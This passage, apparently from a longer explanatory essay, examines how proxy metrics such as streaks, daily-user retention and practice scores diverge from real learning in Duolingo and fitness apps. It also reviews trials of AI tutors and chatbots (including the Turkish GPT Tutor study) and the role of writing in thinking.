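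These outcomes, which included weight and blood test results, are still proxies for not getting diabetes (medicine calls them surrogate endpoints), but they are much closer to that goal than messages opened or answers rated highly. The trial had no untreated group, so the case for the app also depends on older evidence that the human programme works. The trial is still the best evidence here that an automated coach can help prevent diabetes.

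### The firm's own proxy

Companies that make fitness trackers also have their own metrics to raise. The programmer Kent Beck gives an example in *My Fitbit Buzzed and I Understood Enshittification*. His Fitbit started buzzing during walks to tell him, "It looks like you're exercising." He already knew that and hadn't asked for the alert, so he tried to work out why anyone would build it.

Beck imagines a product owner at Fitbit who has to ship automatic exercise detection. If the feature works silently, the product owner has no evidence that anyone values it, and they need that evidence to show that the feature is a success and, Beck supposes, to keep their job. So they add a notification, and each time a user looks at it or taps it, that counts as usage of the feature. When some users complain, the team adds a way to switch the notification off but leaves it on by default, since most people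 will never find the setting. The watch becomes slightly more annoying even though everyone has acted sensibly by the standards of their job.

In Beck's story, responses to an alert serve as the measure of a feature's usefulness, but they can rise even if the wearer takes no more steps. Beck has no inside knowledge of Fitbit, and the company may have had a better reason for the alert. A reader who replied to Beck appreciates the same feature on an Apple Watch. A count of responses would not distinguish that reader from an irritated Beck, at least until Beck turned the alert off in a setting three menus deep.

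## Streaks and daily use in language-learning apps

Beck could only guess which numbers Fitbit's product team was trying to raise, but Duolingo, a free language-learning app launched in 2012, has published many of its own and some of the algorithms it uses to raise them. By the third quarter of 2026, Duolingo had 64.9 million daily users, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026).

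The app's best-known feature is the *streak*, the number of days in a row someone has completed a lesson. A missed day resets it to zero unless the user has a "Streak Freeze". Users also earn experience points (XP) for finishing lessons and games, and weekly league leaderboards rank them against other learners by XP.

Two minutes of practice can extend a streak as much as an hour does. Someone with a 400-day streak who is too tired to study the French subjunctive can keep the streak by repeating an early lesson on ordering coffee, which teaches them almost nothing. PocketGamer.biz's *Duolingo is restoring lost streaks for a limited time* reports that more than 10 million people have streaks of a year or longer, about a fifth of those who log in every day. For one month in 2026, Duolingo let people recover lost streaks of at least 30 days. A restored streak is no longer an accurate record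 of consecutive days, but it still gives people a reason to return each day.

### The figure the company steers by

By 2018, Duolingo's growth in daily users had stalled. To find out what might restart it, Duolingo sorted everyone who had ever used the app into seven groups each day. Four groups had used the app that day: new users, "current" users who had also been active in the past week, and two groups returning after longer absences. The other three had been away for up to a week, up to a month, or longer. Its data scientists then tracked what share of each group moved to another group from one day to the next.

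They simulated improving each of these rates by 2 per cent a month. Improving the *current user retention rate* (CURR), the share of current users who come back the next day, had the biggest effect on the number of daily users. Small changes in CURR compound. If, hypothetically, 90 per cent of current users returned each day, the average run of daily use would last ten days, and at 91 per cent it would last eleven. Going from 95 to 96 per cent would extend it from 20 days to 25. Duolingo set up a team to raise CURR, and by 2023 the company had four times as many daily users as in 2019. In August 2026 CX Dive reported that CURR was still the retention figure the company watched most, and that it had risen by about a percentage point in a year to a record high.

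Duolingo puts a lot of effort into raising these figures, and that effort is growing. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that the company runs hundreds of A/B tests a week, in which random groups of users get different versions of the app. The tests have mostly improved retention. In the latest month the company ran about 90 per cent more of them than a year earlier, with only 10 per cent more staff. It also set aside $11.4 million that quarter for a company-wide bonus tied to growth in daily users, as 24/7 Wall St. notes. Tying pay to this number makes surrogation more likely, as Choi, Hecht and Tayler found, though Duolingo's staff may well remember that daily users are only a stand-in for learning.

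### Predicting when a word will be forgotten

One of Duolingo's algorithms started much closer to learning. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, set out to predict when a learner will forget a word, so that the app can bring it back for practice. They call the method half-life regression. It begins with a forgetting curve:

*p* = 2^(−Δ/*h*)

Here *p* is the probability of recalling the word, Δ is the time since the learner last practised it, and *h* is its half-life in memory. If a word has a half-life of three days, the learner has a 50 per cent chance of recalling it after three days and a 25 per cent chance after six. The model estimates the half-life as 2^(Θ·*x*), where *x* describes the learner's history with the word, such as how often they got it right or wrong, and Θ is a set of weights. Duolingo's previous method, the Leitner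 flashcard system, is a special case in which each right answer doubles the half-life and each wrong answer halves it.

Half-life regression instead finds the weights that minimise the following quantity, summed over millions of practice records, where hats mark the model's estimates:

(*p* − *p̂*)² + α(*h* − *ĥ*)² + λ‖Θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the share of times the learner recalled the word and the share the model predicted. The second is the same difference for the half-life. Nobody can observe a half-life, so Settles and Meeder calculate it from the observed recall and the time elapsed. The third term discourages large weights, which might only fit noise. The constants α and λ set how much the second and third terms count.

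This is a decent proxy for knowing vocabulary, since it is built from learners' attempts to remember words. In a test on historical data, the model's predictions of recall were off by 0.128 on average, compared with 0.235 for the Leitner system and 0.175 for guessing the average recall rate every time. But the model was slightly worse than Leitner at ranking words by how likely a learner was to remember them, and that ranking decides which words come up for practice.

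Settles and Meeder then tried the model on users, and here the outcome they measured was no longer memory. It was the share of people doing an activity who came back to do it again the next day:

| Experiment | Any activity | New lessons | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life regression against Leitner (just under 1 million users, six weeks) | +0.3% | +0.3% | −7.3% |
| Half-life regression without word-specific weights against the version with them (3.3 million users, two weeks) | +12.0% | +1.7% | +9.5% |

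In the first experiment, only the fall in practice was statistically significant. Settles and Meeder took it as a good sign, because many users had said they practised just to keep their skill icons gold. They adopted the model, but users then complained that some words seemed to fade however often they practised them. The team traced this to the weights for individual words and removed those weights. Practice went up after this change, and the team counted the rise as an improvement too.

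Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but the practice figures can't show whether people remember more words if both a fall and a rise in practice can count as success. A vocabulary test a month later could have shown this, but neither experiment included one. The paper's headline figure, a 12 per cent increase in engagement, is also easy to misread because it compares the second version with the flawed first version, and "any activity" included things like forum discussions.

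### Choosing the reminder

The second algorithm, which Yancey and Settles published in 2020, selects the messages that Duolingo's owl mascot sends to people who haven't practised yet. It is a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options, records how often each succeeds, and gradually chooses the more successful ones more often. The options are pre-written reminders, and a completed lesson counts as a success. Duolingo's published data from the system record whether the user "converted within 2 hours".

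Duolingo explains that simply counting the lessons that follow a reminder would be misleading, because people with long streaks usually do a lesson whatever message they get. A reminder written for them therefore looks more effective than it is. Suppose 60 per cent of its recipients complete a lesson, but 59 per cent of similar users do so after other reminders. Another message, aimed at people who rarely practise, may get only 10 per cent to do a lesson, against 7 per cent for comparable users. The second message has the larger effect, at three percentage points rather than one. Duolingo's algorithm therefore scores each reminder against others sent to the same type of learner.

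It also lowers the score of a reminder the user has seen recently, because messages lose their effect with repetition. The penalty fades along the same forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary. That curve helps the app bring back a word before the learner forgets it, but forgetting a reminder is useful because the message can then seem fresh again.

Duolingo developed the system using about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Within weeks of testing it on users, the company saw more of them completing lessons more often, and it credits the system with bringing back tens of thousands of new learners. The comparison with similar users is more convincing evidence of a real effect on behaviour than a raw count of taps would be. But the reward is the same for a difficult new lesson as for the easiest one available, and the company reports no test of learning in its account of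 the system.

### What users have learned

Duolingo has tested learning separately, and the results are fairly good for people who keep going. *Evaluating the reading and listening outcomes of beginning-level Duolingo courses*, by Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues, tested 225 American adults who had finished the beginners' material in Spanish or French. They had started with little or no knowledge of the language and used no other learning tool. The company says they did as well in reading and listening as university students after four semesters, in less than half the time. *The Effectiveness of Duolingo English Courses in Developing Reading and Listening Proficiency*, a similar study by Jiang, Peters and colleagues, tested 245 learners of English who had also completed the basic content.

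Everyone in these two samples had finished the material, so we can infer little from the results about a typical person who downloads the app. University students who complete four semesters are persistent too, which makes the comparison fairer than it first looks. But deleting an app is much easier than dropping out of a degree course, so the people who finish the app's course may be unusually keen.

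*The effectiveness of Duolingo in developing receptive and productive language knowledge* (Smith, Jiang and Peters, 2024) found that 48 people who studied Spanish for about 27 hours over three months improved on every measure, including speaking and writing. *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation* (González-Fernández and de la Viña, 2025) compared Duolingo with classroom teaching among 337 Spanish speakers learning English over 16 weeks. The app group improved more in general proficiency and in recognising vocabulary, the classroom group improved more in listening, and the two were about level in producing vocabulary. This is probably the best evidence here that the app can compete with a class, though differences between the people in each group could explain some of the results.

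*The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2023) is the study most relevant to streaks. It gave 787 learners of Spanish or French a written and a spoken test. To retake the tests six months later and receive a $100 gift card, they had to log in at least twice a week. Only 427 met the requirements, and the final sample was 287. Duolingo funded the work through a grant, and Plonsky also co-wrote the two studies of people who had finished their courses.

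The average participant in the final sample completed a lesson on 155 days and spent 51 hours in the app. Average written scores rose from 28 to 32 per cent in French and from 27 to 32 per cent in Spanish. Average spoken scores rose from 12 to 17 per cent in French and from 27 to 30 per cent in Spanish. These are small gains for half a year of nearly daily practice, and some of the improvement could have come from taking the same kind of test twice. The tests may also have been too hard for beginners to show everything they had learned. Sudina and Plonsky add that most participants hadn't covered enough new material to leave the beginner level.

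They also checked which kinds of use went with larger gains. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Use over six months | Correlation with spoken gains | Correlation with written gains |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one lesson | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Total minutes | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Lessons completed | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| End-of-level reviews | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The measure in the first row is close to what a streak counts, and it barely correlated with learning. One reason is that nearly everyone practised most days, which left little variation. When Sudina and Plonsky adjusted for this in a similar measure, the number of logins, its correlation with spoken gains rose from 0.14 to 0.46, but its correlation with written gains reached only 0.11. The adjustment assumes that the same pattern holds for people who practise much less often, whom the study excluded. The results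 suggest that among people who already practise nearly every day, the number of days is a poor guide to who is learning more, but they don't show that daily practice is useless.

### A better number for daily experiments

Efficacy studies take months, which is too slow for choosing between two versions of a button. Duolingo therefore built a faster proxy for learning, which took several attempts. It first counted completed sessions, but this favoured people who repeated short, easy ones. In 15 minutes a learner might finish five easy sessions or three hard ones. Duolingo then counted total time, but found that changes to the leaderboards raised the total mostly among a small group of competitive users who "were already doing more than enough". So it aimed to increase the share of learners who spend at least 15 minutes a day.

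The current version, called Time Spent Learning Well, also distinguishes between activities:

minutes on the main course path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons

Fifteen minutes of new lessons counts as 15 minutes in the measure, while 15 minutes of a timed matching game counts as 7.5. Duolingo also switched its monthly challenges from earning XP to completing quests, because people had been able to earn XP in bulk in the last few days of the month. It raised the XP for lessons on the path, which added about 1.8 million minutes a day to the measure. That is only a few seconds for the average daily user, but it came from matching the reward more closely to the goal, without making the app more insistent.

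Duolingo justifies the formula by citing Sudina and Plonsky's finding that completed lessons were the strongest predictor of gains. This supports favouring new lessons over games, but gives less support for counting minutes. When Sudina and Plonsky included both minutes and lessons in a model of written gains, minutes added almost no predictive power. End-of-level reviews were the best predictor of spoken gains, yet the formula gives "level review" only half weight. Duolingo has reorganised its courses since the study, so the two kinds of review may not be quite the same. The company can't simply go back to counting lessons, because that would again reward people for repeating easy ones. Duolingo says it is still refining the formula, which is already a much better guide to learning than a streak.

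### "They can't learn if they churn"

That is Duolingo's short case for retention ("churn" is the industry's word for leaving), and the full case is strong. Learning a language takes a long time, and many people give up early. Even an excellent lesson can't help someone who has deleted the app. Returning regularly also helps in itself, because people remember more when they spread practice out. Settles and Meeder cite the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who needed half as many repetitions to learn nonsense syllables when he spread them over three days. On this view, even the coffee lesson is worthwhile, because it keeps the habit alive until the learner has more time and energy.

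Learning requires some retention, but raising retention further doesn't necessarily raise learning, because the total depends on both the number of days people use the app and how much they learn on each. If a new feature brings people back on 5 per cent more days but makes the average day 10 per cent less instructive, CURR rises while total learning falls by about 5.5 per cent.

How much an extra day of use helps therefore depends largely on the learner. A reminder to someone about to quit in the first week may make the difference between learning some Spanish and learning none, but one more day adds very little for someone on day 900 who replays an easy lesson before bed. Most daily users are closer to the second case, at least in how established their habit is. By Duolingo's own count, about 90 per cent of them were already current users by 2023.

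Use and learning can also rise together. Duolingo added a card at the end of each level that explained how the learner's proficiency had improved. People then studied more, came back more often, and moved up levels more frequently, which gave them harder exercises. Moving up levels doesn't test proficiency the way a language test would, but it is a more promising sign of learning than a longer streak.

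Duolingo could test the argument directly with the experiments it already runs. It could take the two randomly assigned groups from an experiment on a streak feature and invite everyone in them, including people who had quit the app, to take a language test six months later. Studies of people who finished a course can't settle the question, because they leave out the people whom streaks and reminders are supposed to keep from quitting.

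In 2026 Duolingo openly gave up some revenue for growth. Sriram (2026) reported in *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast* that the company was putting engagement first and that its revenue forecast fell short of what Wall Street expected. Sanders reports that the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in November that the plan for the year had been to prioritise "teaching better and user growth", and that the company would put more emphasis on making money now that growth had accelerated. Von Ahn described an internal guardrail against making the app any worse for people who don't pay.

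That guardrail usefully protects free users from extra friction, but it doesn't check whether they are learning. "Teaching better and user growth" also leaves open what happens when the two conflict. The daily-user figure is also becoming a less reliable measure of language learning, because the app now teaches other subjects. Von Ahn said its chess course had reached 10 million daily users, some of whom presumably study no language.

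On the same call, Duolingo said it is moving Video Call, which offers conversation practice with an AI character, from its most expensive subscription to a cheaper one, where about ten times as many people can use it. The feature used to cost the company about 30 cents a call and now costs well under one cent, mainly because Duolingo switched to open models. Practising conversation is much closer to the goal of speaking a language than tapping through an easy lesson to save a streak, but Duolingo would still need a speaking test to find out how much the calls help.

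## AI tutors, correct answers and lasting knowledge

A pupil who does her algebra homework with a chatbot can hand in ten correct answers and still fail to solve an eleventh problem on her own. The ten answers show her *performance*, which is how well she does a task now, perhaps with help. *Learning* is what she can do later without help. Performance is most of what teachers see and apps record. For homework, it used to be a tolerable proxy for learning, because a pupil who kept getting the answers right had usually worked them out herself.

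Performance and learning can move in opposite directions even without AI. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember more afterwards. Examples include spacing practice over several days and *retrieval*, or trying to recall something instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage recalled more of it after five minutes than students who had practised recalling it, but less after a week.

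People also tend to remember material better if they produced it themselves, which matters for apps that turn lecture notes into a deck of flashcards in seconds. *User-Generated Digital Flashcards Yield Better Learning Than Premade Flashcards*, a 2023 paper by Steven Pan and colleagues, reports this effect for flashcards. Someone writing a card has to decide what matters in the chapter and how to phrase it, and a generated deck removes that work. But it also saves hours that a disciplined student could spend on self-testing, and a student who would never have made cards is surely better off with a generated deck than with none.

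### How much it feels like learning

Asking students how much they have learned is not a reliable substitute for testing them. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, 2019) taught 149 Harvard students two physics topics, one through a polished lecture and the other through an active class. Both formats used the same slides and handouts. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before getting the same solution.

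On a twelve-question test at the end of each class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations (SD) higher after active teaching than after a lecture, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 SD lower and said they would prefer lectures for all their physics classes. Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easier than it was.

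Not everyone makes this mistake. The medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from the active session, perhaps because people with a degree are better at judging their own learning. But in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in courses with little. A company that tunes an AI tutor on thumbs-up ratings from beginners could easily produce the equivalent of the polished lecture.

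### A thousand pupils in Turkey

The best-known experiment on AI and learning took place at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. An earlier version was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and the added words make the title more accurate. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the study in 2025.

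Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam in which every question resembled a practice problem. The classes differed only in the help available during practice. One group had its textbooks and notes. Another had "GPT Base", a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with much longer instructions. For every problem, teachers had supplied a correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The instructions required the model to ask for the pupil's own work first, give as little help as possible, and never reveal the full solution.

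The scores below combine the average of the group without AI with the estimated effect of each tool:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores about the same. Anyone looking only at the practice scores would have thought GPT Tutor was a great success, and its users also believed that they had done better in the exam. Users of GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse.

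Bastani and colleagues have decent evidence that the harm came from copying answers. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 got these problems right only 51 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers lowered practice scores. If pupils had studied its faulty reasoning, they should also have done worse on the matching exam questions, but faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no detectable effect there. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although pupils who read the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors.

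A current model would get nearly all of these problems right. That would probably raise practice scores with a plain chatbot much further without helping pupils who copy, since copying a correct answer is no better practice than copying a wrong one. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in withholding answers and in having the correct ones, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it measured what pupils could do unaided within the hour and gives little evidence of what they remembered a month later.

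### Essays and code

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Yizhou Fan and colleagues found a similar gap in writing. University students who revised an essay with ChatGPT improved it more than students who had a human expert, a writing-analysis tool or no extra help, but they did not learn detectably more about the subject.

For programmers, the corresponding test is whether they understand code they have just produced. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could produce the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

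The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them had spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The scores differed most on finding bugs, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

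Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
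| Began by asking it a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Nobody assigned people to these groups, so more curious people may ask better questions and also do better on quizzes. The groups are also tiny, and the top row is only anecdotal evidence from two developers. Most of the users in the upper half of the table scored about the same as people who had no AI, so the table doesn't show that AI helps learners who use it well.

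*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested students on their own programs right after a session and again 48 hours later. On the first quiz, the 26 students who had worked alone scored 53 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the 29 who had used ChatGPT. The gap was the same on the second quiz, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with but forgot no faster. They had also spent 5.9 minutes on one of the tasks, about half as long as the students without AI.

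Using AI may also make people more likely to give up when they later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI, but once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers and so miss the experience of working through difficulties.

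These studies are all experiments set up by researchers. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses logs from the maths platform ALEKS to study ordinary use, and concludes that generative AI has cut both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they build. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Logs can't show what would have happened without AI, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments, but they make it less likely that the problem exists only in laboratories.

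### Trials in which AI helped

Greg Kestin, one of the Harvard physicists behind the 2019 study, later tested an AI tutor against active teaching, the method that had beaten the lecture. The tutor led students through problems one step at a time, using solutions that the course team had prepared. Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor as in the active class, and in less time. But the students were tested immediately afterward, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) notes, so the result reflects initial learning more than retention.

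AI-generated hints can also be as good as human ones. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 participants, scores rose by 17 per cent with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85 per cent with no help. ChatGPT's hints did slightly better than the human tutors', but the difference could have been due to chance.

A World Bank pilot in Nigeria offered secondary pupils six weeks of after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, guided by teachers. Martín De Simone and colleagues found in 2025 that pupils who had a place scored 0.23 SD higher in English than those who did not. This is a useful gain in schools with few resources. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so the figure combines the effect of Copilot with that of extra English lessons guided by a teacher.

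*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the result that fits least well with the Turkish study. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and most of those used ordinary ChatGPT with no special instructions. All the students took a test without AI straight afterwards, and returned a week later for another test and a second essay, again without AI.

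Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead of the others' average of 50.0 per cent. Their second essays also scored 0.24 SD higher, based on the average of an AI grader's scores and those of human graders who didn't know which group each student was in. Both of the later differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the first gain may reflect cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. No one broke the rules in the second session, so the later results don't have this problem.

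The averages combine students who used AI in different ways, a split that resembles the one among Shen and Tamkin's developers. Contractor and Reyes had an assistant read the chat logs. Of the students who used AI, 61 per cent used it only to help them understand or improve their work, 9 per cent only had it do the work, and 27 per cent did both. The first essays of the 9 per cent scored 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later scored 0.14 SD below. This group had only six or seven students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a large advantage on the first essay and none on the second is what one would expect if ChatGPT had written the first.

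The largest trial, reported by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, measured learning over whole terms among 7,200 students in 55 applied science and maths classes. The researchers helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would suit their own students, such as tutors that asked questions, practice for exams, and simulated companies whose staff students could interview. They randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term, then compared how much the two groups' exam results had changed from earlier years.

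Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when the analysis counted each student and by 0.26 SD when it counted each class. The student figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The exams were mostly on paper, in person and supervised. Two of the researchers who ran the Turkish trial, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on this one, so the different results can't be put down to one team favouring AI and the other doubting it. The trial can't show which of the 33 kinds of tool helped, or how much of the gain came from instructors rethinking their courses.

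Engagement and satisfaction did not detectably change, though both estimates were slightly negative. A university that judged these tools by course ratings and activity logs would have concluded that they had no effect, even though its students were learning noticeably more.

### What separates the good results from the bad

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* concludes that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide it, but that handing tasks over to it without such guidance improves performance "with no real learning gains". The first claim fits the evidence well, but the second is a little too strong. Contractor and Reyes's students had plain ChatGPT and no teaching advice, and on average they seem to have learned slightly more.

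Contractor and Reyes also gathered six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool as a tutor:

| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI to withhold answers (the Turkish trial) | +0.18 SD |
| Written advice to learners | +0.22 SD |
| A set sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
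| A tutor that breaks the task into steps | No detectable difference |
| Written advice to learners, in another study | Less pasting of questions, but no better exam scores |

These figures compare guided use of AI with unguided use, not with using no AI. In Turkey, the 0.18 SD improvement only brought pupils back to the level of those with textbooks. Good design can therefore remove a harm without producing a benefit, and a company that tests its tutor only against its ordinary chatbot could not tell whether the tutor helps pupils learn or only avoids the chatbot's harm.

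The most useful design feature is probably requiring learners to try something before the AI helps. GPT Tutor prompted pupils to show their work, and most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required an attempt or an explanation before giving answers. Supplying the AI with correct solutions, as Kestin and the Turkish teachers did, also helps, though this matters less now that models make fewer mistakes in school subjects.

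Differences in time spent on the task explain much of the remaining disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's students had a fixed period and few other things to do, so when ChatGPT saved them some writing, they spent more time reading. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to work as fast as they could. At home, a student who finishes early usually stops working. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored just as well. The fast finishers may have been less interested to begin with, but the finding is consistent with the trials.

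Incentives matter as well, and Contractor and Reyes set out how in a small model. A student divides effort between research, *r*, and writing, *w*. Both add to knowledge, *K*, and the quality of the essay, *Q*, depends on the writing and on what the student knows:

*K* = θ₁*r* + θ₂*w*

*Q* = *w* + φ*K*

The θs are the amounts of knowledge that each kind of effort yields, and φ is how much of that knowledge shows in the essay. The student values both knowledge and a good essay, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. In the model, AI can tutor the student, which raises θ₁ by τ. It can also write the essay, and then *Q* no longer depends on anything the student does.

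If we set all the other constants to 1, as Contractor and Reyes do in an illustration, a student who makes the best choice of effort ends up with these amounts of knowledge:

| How much AI helps with research | Student writes the essay | AI writes the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (τ = 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Each hour yields half as much again (τ = 0.5) | 7.5 | 3.25 |
| Each hour yields twice as much (τ = 1) | 11 | 5 |

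The units are arbitrary, but a student who has AI write the essay needs AI to double how much they learn from a given amount of reading to match a student with no AI. Part of the loss comes from missing the practice of writing, and the rest comes from reading less, because what the student learns no longer affects the essay. Before AI, the essay grade was a proxy that gave even students who cared only about grades a reason to learn, since they had to learn something to get the grade. Delegating the essay removes that reason.

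Li and colleagues' results may have been good partly because a supervised exam gave their students a reason to learn the material. The students could leave as much of their practice to the AI as they liked, but they would still have to take the exam alone.

### Study modes

AI companies now offer this kind of restraint as a feature. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI added Study Mode to ChatGPT, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini. All three use questions, hints and smaller steps instead of giving a finished answer as an ordinary chat would, and Study Mode also checks what the student has understood. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an Explanatory mode that explains its choices as it writes code, and a Learning mode that leaves some of the code for the user to write.

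These modes mainly withhold the immediate full solution, and not very firmly. Study Mode launched as a set of instructions to the model, and students could switch it off mid-conversation. Models also don't always follow such instructions. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial rewrote the instructions repeatedly, but the tutor still gave away details and answered questions that students were supposed to discuss.

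GPT Tutor was effectively a study mode, but pupils used it under conditions that few households could match. Those in the GPT Tutor group could not switch to GPT Base, and a teacher and an assistant watched the room to make sure that nobody opened another website. A student at home who tires of being asked what they have tried so far can open an ordinary chat in the next tab or go to a competitor. The trial therefore shows what happens when pupils have to use a tutor that withholds answers, whereas students choose whether to use a study mode.

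Trials have not settled how much AI tutors designed for teaching help students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, Google's family of models tuned for teaching, with British pupils on the maths platform Eedi. Human tutors checked each message before it went out and approved the vast majority without edits. This suggests the messages were good, but the study did not measure longer-term learning, and a student using Gemini alone has no tutor checking its messages. In *StudentBench* (2026), adults preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. They were tested immediately, and no group practised without a tutor, so practice could account for much of the gain in both groups.

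*StudentBench* also ranks AI models as teachers, using expert tutors' ratings and the models' behavior in conversation. Developers need a quick measure like this because a model may be out of date before a six-month study of memory ends. But the ranking doesn't measure how much students learned, and if companies train models to rank higher, they may get tutors that experts rate highly whether or not students learn from them.

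The students who would gain the most from a study mode are probably the least likely to use it. A survey cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found that 54 per cent of college students in science, technology, engineering and maths used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. Students in the first group may welcome a tutor that withholds answers, but they would probably have learned a fair amount from an ordinary chatbot anyway. Those who want a shortcut have little reason to turn study mode on, especially when an assignment is due.

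## Writing tools and the thinking done in writing

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT improved students' essays without detectably teaching them more about the subject. That matters less at work, where the report may be all that anyone needs. But many writers say they find out what they think by writing it down. If they are right, people who have AI write for them also hand over some of the thinking, and they may struggle when a colleague asks them to justify what they sent.

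### How writing changes what the writer thinks

In *Writing, Briefly* (2005), Paul Graham, a programmer and investor known for his essays, tells writers to expect 80 per cent of an essay's ideas to come after they start writing, and half of the ideas they started with to be wrong. The figures are only his impression, but his *Putting Ideas into Words* (2022) gives a plausible reason for them. An idea can seem complete until someone tries to put it into words and notices the gaps. Blekhman's *Just start writing* describes labs that instead treat writing as the chore left over after the "real" work, an attitude Blekhman admits to having shared for years.

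Linda Flower and John Hayes studied how people write by asking them to think aloud as they wrote. In *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), they concluded that writers keep switching between planning, wording and reviewing rather than doing them in separate stages, and that writers change their goals in response to what they learn along the way. For example, someone who sets out to defend a proposal may discover in the third paragraph that the main objection is correct.

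Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, in *The Psychology of Written Composition* (1987), distinguish *knowledge telling* from *knowledge transforming*. In knowledge telling, writers search their memory for something on the topic, write it down, and let it remind them of the next thing. In knowledge transforming, writers work on what to claim and how to put it to their readers at the same time, and trouble with one can force a change in the other. For example, a writer who can't justify joining two sentences with "therefore" may realise that the second doesn't follow from the first. Either process can produce a competent page, but a tool that takes over knowledge telling probably replaces much less of the writer's thinking than one that takes over knowledge transforming.

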